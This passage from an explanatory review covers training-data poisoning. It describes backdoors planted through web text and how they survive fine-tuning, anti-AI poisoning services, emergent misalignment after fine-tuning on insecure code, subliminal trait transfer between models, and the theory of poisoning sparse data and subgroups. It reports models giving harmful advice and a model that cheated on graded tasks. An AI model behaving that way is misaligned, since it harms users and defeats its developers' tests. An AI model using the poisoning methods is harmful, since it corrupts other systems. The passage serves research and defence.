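A larger uncertainty comes from combining the results of two experiments. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, including a long run of gibberish. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, on pages that were otherwise clean. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of pages, an attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments into the dataset to match the 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents, which would mean trying to plant them on more than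 six million pages. Nobody has tested which estimate is closer to the truth.

Dataset preparation might remove gibberish anyway. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands.

### Does planted behaviour survive later training?

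The poison also has to survive fine-tuning to affect a released chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they had poisoned in pretraining, and research on whether poison survives fine-tuning has produced conflicting results.

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could give a model a general preference for one of two brands, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted statements in favour of one brand, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. To measure the preference, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences that were identical except for the brand names. A model trained without the planted statements gave a higher probability to the sentence favouring that brand slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to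 that rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Added preference after pretraining | Added preference after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining gave all the models about the same preference, but the larger ones kept much less of it after fine-tuning. The decline with model size is not perfectly steady. The test had only 20 new comparisons for each of three brand pairs, so the difference between the two largest models could be due to chance.

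Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behaviour planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data, grew stronger with model size and did not change scores on capability tests. This seems to contradict the results for brands.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams planted different kinds of behaviour. Hu and colleagues tied theirs to a particular cue that clean fine-tuning data seldom or never contains, so fine-tuning on such data should do little to change the model's response to the cue. A preference between brands can affect the answer to any question about them, and training on ordinary helpful conversations may push a model towards balanced answers even if none mentions Boeing or Airbus. If larger models learn this general tendency better, they would lose more of the planted preference. Neither team tested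 this explanation.

The studies also differed in how much text they used for training. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so at a given poisoning rate, models of all sizes received the same amount of poison. Graf and colleagues used more text for larger models, so at the same rate, those models received more poison. This should have helped the larger models retain the preference, which makes the decline in Graf and colleagues' table more surprising.

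The model sizes overlap only slightly. Hu and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so the evidence for a contradiction comes from a few models of around a billion parameters. They also counted an attack as successful if the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts. Even a behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would meet that criterion about 81% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

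The results of Zhang and colleagues do not fully support an explanation based only on the kind of behaviour. They planted preferences between products without using a trigger, and these remained measurable after fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of model size. Safety training did suppress their backdoor for harmful requests, which had a trigger. However, the trigger often made those models write incoherent text, so they were not safe in every sense. The researchers suspect that their models had trained on too little text to learn the intended response, so a more capable model might have kept it.

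Zhang and colleagues also point to a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of poisoned data, which gave them much more control than someone who can only post text on the web. To find out what determines whether a planted behaviour survives, researchers would have to plant several kinds of behaviour in the same models, using the same amount of poison and the same fine-tuning.

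### Have real attempts changed a model?

People are already trying to poison training data. The clearest example for text is Poison Fountain, a web service whose developer wants to disrupt AI training. Website owners can set up their sites to send Poison Fountain's pages, instead of the real content, to programs that collect text for AI companies. The pages look like ordinary documentation or code but contain deliberate mistakes.

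In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of the Poison Fountain service towards training sets. They checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one error in 68%, such as a baseball team that does not exist or code that does the opposite of what it should. They then searched the monthly Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address, but none from a website that someone else had set up to pass on its output.

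They also ran newly collected output through public filtering programs. The filters for code accepted 93.6% of the poisoned files, compared with 95.0% of files from real software projects. For ordinary text, the share that survived ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the filter. The dataset that uses the code filters takes its files from public software projects, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to such a project. This makes the result for code less alarming than it looks.

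Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even this comparison overstates Poison Fountain's potential, because those 100 documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, while Poison Fountain generates a different text with different mistakes each time. Scattered errors may act like random label noise, which does limited harm when there are plenty of correct examples. If the service reached many more crawlers, it might make training data somewhat worse in general, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

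The researchers did find one page from another project in FineWeb, a public dataset that developers use for pretraining. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time. They found it in two monthly parts of the dataset that together contain more than 443 million documents. Such material can therefore pass from a website through Common Crawl into a released training set, but this one page is very unlikely to have changed a model. FineWeb's archives end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could not contain its pages. The researchers did not train a model on the output of any of these tools.

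Other known efforts include Nightshade, a program that artists use to alter their pictures before AI companies collect them, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, which some researchers suspect of trying to influence chatbots.

Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks through expired domains by comparing images in two datasets with the originals and checking whether the websites had changed hands. They found no sign of deliberate poisoning, although for the larger dataset they examined only a sample of the websites with altered images. One suspicious domain in the smaller dataset belonged to a company that was showing advertisements in place of the old pictures.

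*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which someone planted a hidden behaviour in an AI system, activated it later and caused widespread damage. This does not rule out smaller attacks, because an attacker could have poisoned a model without completing that whole sequence.

There is still no well-documented public case in which poison planted on the web changed a deployed model's weights as its author intended. The absence of such a case is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because companies rarely publish their training data and outsiders therefore cannot search it for planted documents. A company that did not know a backdoor's trigger could also test its model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

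## Why can a small set of bad examples change a model's conduct in general?

In the experiments above, models learned what the poisoned documents contained, such as gibberish after a trigger or a preference for one brand. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that does not appear in the training examples. In early 2025 researchers reported that a chatbot they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also praised Nazi ideology and suggested hiring a hitman. Unlike users' messages to Tay, the training examples contained no hatred. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" is the usual word for conduct that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

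### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the original, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as a line that lets anyone on the computer overwrite a file, and did not warn of the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

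The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of boredom, for example, it suggested trying expired medicines. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

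The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had picked those eight questions because they elicited interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions the team fixed in advance.

Three control experiments tested simpler explanations.

| Fine-tuning data | Explanation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code for the same kind of request | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect | No broad misalignment |
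| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model has only lost its habit of refusing | More compliance, but not the same broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, which the user requested for a legitimate purpose | The code itself causes the effect | No broad misalignment |

The third control is the most informative because it used the same insecure programs as the original dataset and changed only the requests. In the original, users wanted working code and got a hidden flaw, whereas in the control they asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the effect comes from the intention the answers imply. Someone who secretly hands over dangerous code is probably malicious or careless, which isn't true of someone who gives it to a teacher on request.

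Later work weakened this result somewhat. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the third control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the training requests, mentioning class materials and "legitimate purposes", 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone did not cause the misalignment. In the same test, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. A legitimate purpose thus prevented most of the effect, but GPT-4.1 still showed some of it when prompts resembled the training requests.

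### Training may strengthen a kind of speaker

Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people and characters, including patient teachers, internet trolls and villains in novels. A model predicts the next word better if it represents what kind of person is speaking. Researchers call this representation a persona.

A network fine-tuned on insecure code can lower its loss by learning a narrow rule that applies only to programming, or by strengthening an existing persona that would write bad code and also give cruel advice. The data doesn't favour the narrow rule. It contains no conversations with bored users, for example, so what the model would say to them doesn't affect the loss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites evidence that adjusting a persona gives gradient descent a steeper path to a low loss.

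At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They worked with activations, the numbers that the units in a layer pass on. A second network broke these numbers down into 2.1 million features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The researchers picked the 1,000 features that had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested their effects by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction while the model writes:

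$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Positive steering made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and negative steering suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. This suggests the feature contributes to misalignment, because changing it should make little difference if it only accompanied misalignment.

Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest activated mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features activated on sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

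Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by another method in 2025. As *Where is the Mind?* explains, they prompted a model first to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared its activations:

$$v = \text{average } h \text{ with the trait} - \text{average } h \text{ without it}$$

Researchers have used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to personality traits, to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's personality. Adding or subtracting these vectors made the change stronger or weaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished chatbot. This supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses personas that already exist.

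It is less clear that a single "evil" direction explains every case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an experiment in which removing one direction from a model's activations at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The researchers had found that direction by comparing the misaligned model with the same model before fine-tuning. The misaligned answers evidently depended on the direction, but the experiment does not show that it existed before fine-tuning.

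*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment increased when the direction from a model trained on insecure code was removed from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues had also found that models trained on insecure code more often wrote about control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Bad data probably strengthen a mixture of personas that varies with the dataset.

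### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues wrote incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. Training GPT-4o on any one of these datasets made it broadly misaligned. They then replaced some of the bad answers with good ones, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure.

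These shares are far larger than the share of poisoned documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in pretraining. No clean document contained the trigger in that attack, whereas here the good and bad answers respond to the same kinds of request, so they compete. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, though measured misalignment was still zero.

Which bad examples the model sees also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different 5% subsets of a bad dataset. One produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%.

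Diluting bad data can also hide the effect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of with secure code. They tested the models with and without an instruction to format answers as Python code.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
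| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5% of the training mix was insecure code, the model gave some misaligned answers in the code format. It could easily learn to behave differently in each format, because all the bad answers in the training data were code and all the good ones were conversation.

The researchers got the same result with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had in effect learned a backdoor, although nobody had planted a trigger for harmful advice to bored travellers.

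### How much clean data reverses it?

Clean data can reverse the effect quickly, at least on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. This is about 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

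The repair was also incomplete when Dubiński and colleagues tested for cues. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after it was trained on 10,000 examples of good conversation. With the code format the rate was about ten times higher but only 0.41%, so in this case the clean data had removed most of the hidden effect too.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in their own reversal experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the original experiment, 40 safe examples were enough to reduce misalignment sharply, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared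 and the model could become misaligned again, so much of the apparent change in character had come from a difference in style. This result comes from one model, so it does not overturn the reversal in GPT-4o, but similar checks on answer length would make the GPT-4o result more convincing.

### Which models show the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and used the secure version as the baseline. A judge model scored each version's answers to 240 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the baseline in two training runs.

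| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | both runs |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | second run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | second run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | second run |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent misalignment occurs only above 200 billion parameters, but their results don't divide that sharply by size. Llama's score fell by about as much as Qwen3-235B's in the first run, and by more in the second. The threshold also applies only to training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training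 on other narrow datasets.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn the narrow task without the broader change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, one copy had learned at least 90% of the task before significant misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues were more sceptical of stopping training early, because their Qwen model kept getting better at writing insecure code after its answers began to become misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no convincing case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. Stopping early may work mainly because the model has not yet fitted the bad examples as closely.

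Differences in measurement make these studies hard to compare. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, two judge models scored identical answers and produced misalignment rates of 3.72% and 8.02%. The format of the training data also affects the rate. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewriting advice as a coding task, or a coding task as advice, significantly lowered the rate without changing the content.

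Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, addressed some of these problems by training eight open models on 13 datasets and testing eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They compared nearly every model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. They still found the effect. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways, which a single percentage does not show.

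### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment starts from examples in which a careful reader could find something wrong. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences generated by a model they had instructed to be evil. The resulting model was also misaligned, especially when questions were formatted like the training data. Even these sequences contained a hint of their origin, because numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often.

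Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that no such hint is necessary. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the design:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those answers.
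4. They ask the student about the trait.

After training only on numbers, the student model names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A teacher model can pass on misaligned conduct in the same way.

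The theoretical explanation applies when a teacher model and a student model start with the same weights. Training a trait into the teacher slightly changes its weights, and therefore also slightly changes its answers on unrelated subjects. Training the student to copy those answers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires some of the trait.

If the teacher's weights have changed by a small amount $\Delta$, its outputs have changed by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how strongly each output depends on each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they agree:

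$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher. If their outputs differ, the step points partly towards the teacher, no matter what the training data is about.

A hypothetical network with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Its output on number sequences is $w_1 + w_2$, and its preference for cats is $w_1$. The teacher's $w_1$ rises by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. The student matches that output by raising both weights by 0.5, which raises its preference for cats by 0.5. If another network had the same number output but its preference for cats were $-w_2$, training on the same numbers would lower that preference.

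*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier. They added outputs unrelated to digits to the network, and trained the teacher to recognise digits without training those outputs. They then trained the student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits, although its training included no images of digits and no labels.

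The theorem covers less than these experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first step near the shared start. Over a full training run, the student may find other ways to match the teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect also varies widely between animals and disappears when the numbers are shuffled.

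Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, which suggested that a shared start was essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes this. It reports transfer between models straight out of pretraining that had different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures, though sometimes in only one direction. Models trained on similar language may develop similar internal structures even from different starts, which would let a student pick up the trait.

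A similar dispute concerns LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the network instead of all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to this method, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that it occurs without LoRA. The two papers used different kinds of model, so they may disagree more about when the effect occurs than about whether it exists.

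Subliminal learning can occur through ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase text. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. The effect persisted despite strict checks that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for tigers and found that a single direction in the student's activations carried the preference. Subliminal learning may therefore work through the same kind of internal representation as emergent misalignment.

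### What a bad example teaches

A language model trained on insecure code can learn to write insecure code, but it can also learn what kind of speaker would give such answers, and that affects its answers on every subject. The harm therefore depends on the request as well as the answer, which is why the same insecure programs had such different effects in the third control. By contrast, for an image classifier with a fixed list of classes, a reasonable first guess is that a bad example teaches only its own content, so a husky labelled "wolf" should cause mistakes about huskies.

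A developer who knows that some of the training data contain bad code would probably test the model's code. They would not find the advice about expired medicines that way, and if they asked general questions, they could still miss misconduct that appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the training data.

Subliminal learning is a harder case because the individual examples need not be corrupted in the usual sense. They can be correct paraphrases or ordinary lists of numbers. Their effect depends on which model wrote them, so a developer would need to know the data's source as well as its content.

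Bad examples do not always have such broad effects. Most of the experiments used thousands of uniform, artificial examples. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It helped only when the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was visible. Its misconduct spread beyond its training tasks, but mainly to similar situations.

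## Why is poisoning easiest where data are sparse?

Planted examples have the most effect where there are few correct examples of the same thing to outweigh them. For example, a simple classifier might put its threshold midway between the averages of two classes. With nine low examples at 0 and nine high ones at 10, the threshold is 5. Adding one planted example at 60, labelled "low", moves it to 8. With 99 correct examples in each class, the same planted example moves it only to 5.3.

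An attacker who still wants a threshold of 8 has to raise the low average to 6. With $m$ clean low examples and $k$ planted ones at 60, that requires

$$\frac{60k}{m+k} = 6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k = \frac{m}{9}$$

To poison 10% of a class, an attacker needs one planted example if the class has nine clean ones, 11 if it has 99, and 1,000 if it has 9,000. These numbers depend only on the size of the class under attack, so adding ten million examples of other classes would not change them. The poisoning rate for the whole dataset can therefore be tiny even when the rate in that class is 10%.

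### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general form of this relationship. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples that the most efficient possible learner needs to classify a particular input correctly. In a training set of $N$ examples, the conjecture puts a limit on what any defence can tolerate:

$$\text{tolerable number of poisoned examples} \;\leq\; c\,\frac{N}{n}$$

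Here $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$ or $n$. Intuitively, if an attacker poisons $N/n$ of the $N$ examples, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner is no longer guaranteed the $n$ clean examples it needs.

If $c$ is 1, a training set of a million photos can tolerate up to 10,000 poisoned ones for an input that takes 100 examples to learn, but only ten for an input that takes 100,000. $n$ is larger for rare inputs because it includes every example a learner has to see, not only the relevant ones. If Shibas make up one in 10,000 photos, a learner has to see about 10,000 photos to expect to find one Shiba.

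Wang and colleagues prove the relationship for three artificial tasks. In the first, the learner is given inputs that are already grouped and only has to match each group to one of $k$ labels. It needs about $k$ examples, and poisoning about $N/k$ examples defeats any defence. In the second, the learner has to memorise the labels of $m$ unrelated inputs, as with people's birthdays, and $m$ takes the place of $k$. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points. The relationship remains a conjecture for real photos and text.

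They also support it with a more general argument, which the Shibas can illustrate. Imagine two sources of photos that are identical except that one labels every Shiba "dog" and the other labels every Shiba "fox". A learner cannot distinguish the sources until its data include a Shiba, which takes about 10,000 photos. An attacker can make data from the first source look exactly like data from the second by relabelling the Shibas, about 100 in a million photos. If Shibas were ten times rarer, the learner would need ten times as much data and the attacker would have to change only ten photos in a million.

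The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. Someone who posts material on the web can usually only add examples. But the limit applies to the best possible defence, so an ordinary network may fail with much less poison.

The conjecture also applies to only one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates how much attacks can reduce overall accuracy, because different inputs may require different poisoned examples and one set may not affect them all. This objection matters less when an attacker wants to change the answer for one rare thing.

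### Small groups of people

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove a related result about fairness between two groups. In their model, a fixed share of the training examples is chosen at random, and an attacker can replace those examples with anything. One of their measures of unfairness is the difference in how often the classifier gives each group a favourable answer, such as a job offer.

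In some situations, an attacker can force any learner, even one with unlimited training data, to produce an unfair classifier. The extra unfairness that no learner can avoid is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarer group.

Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 of a million examples, or 1%, and makes all 10,000 look like members of the rarer group.

| Rarer group's share of the data | Real examples left in the group | Planted examples as a share of the group |
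|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 34% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% |

With ten million examples, every count would be ten times as large, but the percentages would stay the same. In the last row, half of the training examples about the group are false.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the attacker knows the data and the learning method and has unlimited computing power. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that the attacker can leave the classifier as accurate as possible while making it very unfair, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the attack.

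*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses real datasets to test what an attacker with fewer advantages can achieve. The attacker tries to make a classifier fail on one subgroup while it works normally for everyone else. They cannot see the training data, but have a separate sample from the same source. In the basic attack, they copy members of the subgroup from that sample, give them a wrong label and add them to the training set. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, and it affects members of the subgroup whom the attacker has never seen.

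The researchers set the amount of poison in proportion to the subgroup's size rather than the whole dataset's. They tested the attack on networks that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or photos of faces to predict gender. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the error rate.

| Planted examples per real member of the subgroup | Income, worst-hit subgroup | Income, ten worst-hit | Faces, worst-hit subgroup | Faces, ten worst-hit |
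|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 40.0 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 14.8 | 40.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 14.4 |

The high figures for the worst-hit subgroups are unreliable. In the income data, where subgroups had only 10 to 100 members, doubling the poison from one to two planted examples per member nearly halved the damage, which suggests that chance plays a large part in such small groups. The averages for the ten worst-hit subgroups rise more steadily and are much lower. Even when wrong labels outnumbered right ones by two to one, the network probably still classified most members of these subgroups correctly, perhaps because it also learned from similar people outside the subgroup.

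Attacks on particular subgroups did more harm in other tests. On CIFAR-10, 126 planted photos, about 0.5% of a training set of 25,000, produced a 74% error rate in one subgroup and had little effect on the rest. On a set of 7,000 faces, 29 planted photos raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

Jagielski and colleagues had no list of subgroups for CIFAR-10, so they used a program to sort the photos into 100 clusters. The attack added 18.7 points to the error in the five worst-hit clusters when the program compared raw pixels, and 32.7 points when it compared features from a late layer of a network. A cluster that is distinct in the network's features is easier to attack because the network can learn a wrong label for it without changing its predictions for neighbouring photos.

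Factors besides small size therefore also make a subgroup vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues expect subgroups near the boundary between two classes to be easier targets, since the network is less confident about them. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks on the same income data and still found large differences between subgroups.

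### Nightshade and image generators

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that an individual could poison an image generator, even one trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, because the attacker has to compete only with the pictures of one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of about 600 million images, more than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the images.

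One poisoning program alters a picture, such as one of a dog, so slightly that people still see the same dog, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. The caption still correctly mentions a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The method resembles the clean-label attack on image classifiers, but it targets a whole concept instead of a single photo.

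Earlier attacks typically had to poison nearly 20% of the training set. With Nightshade, about 100 altered pictures were enough to change what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew for a chosen prompt. The effect also spread to related concepts.

The researchers started with a trained generator and updated it with 100,000 more images, including the 100 poisoned ones. If the update had the same mix as LAION-Aesthetic, it would have contained only 40 clean pictures of a concept that appears in 0.04% of images. The poisoned pictures would have outnumbered these, although the model had already learned the concept from many more pictures. The result applies most directly to companies that keep updating a generator with newly collected pictures.

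Shan and colleagues also varied the number of clean pictures of a concept and found that the number of poisoned pictures needed was always about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, poisoning a concept with 5,000 clean pictures takes 100 poisoned ones, and poisoning a concept with 240,000 takes 4,800. Popular concepts are therefore harder to poison than obscure ones, as expected from the threshold example, though a group of artists could still feasibly produce 4,800 pictures.

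Many artists have adopted the idea. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that protects an artist's style, almost nine million times in total. But downloads do not measure how many altered pictures have reached a training set, and no public evidence shows that these pictures have damaged a released generator.

A company can also remove the poison before training. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) altered pictures with the publicly available protection programs, then trained a network to recognise the alterations. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the network reconstructs the alteration and subtracts it from the picture. This works because the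 alterations have a more regular structure than the pictures.

LightShed needs examples of the program it is meant to defeat. According to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), LightShed failed to remove the alterations made by another program, Mist, while general-purpose image models cleaned protected pictures with better visual quality. A developer may therefore not need a specialised tool. Nightshade makes a good case that sparse concepts are vulnerable, but its practical effect depends on developers not cleaning their data.

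### Why didn't more clean text dilute backdoors?

Nightshade needed more poison as the number of clean pictures grew, whereas about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models, however much clean text they trained on. The likely reason is that clean pictures of dogs counteract the poison, while clean text without the trigger doesn't change what the model learns about the trigger. If so, data for the trigger are as sparse as possible, since there are no clean examples of it.

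This explanation is an interpretation and has not been shown experimentally for language models. Researchers could test it by adding documents to the training data in which the trigger is followed by normal text. If the explanation is right, a modest number of these documents should weaken the backdoor far more than a large amount of unrelated text.

The constant number need not contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, in which the tolerable amount of poison grows with the training set, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence. Wang and colleagues cite earlier theory by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that classifiers can be defended whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, as it does here. If this extends to language models, a defence against 250 poisoned documents should exist in principle, but ordinary pretraining does not provide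 it.

### Did Russian propaganda poison chatbots?

Many subjects in the news are also sparsely covered. When little credible material exists on a subject, whatever material does exist dominates. Such a subject is called a data void, a term first used in discussing search engines. An invented story about a famous politician may attract hundreds of fact-checks, but one about a laboratory in Armenia may attract none.

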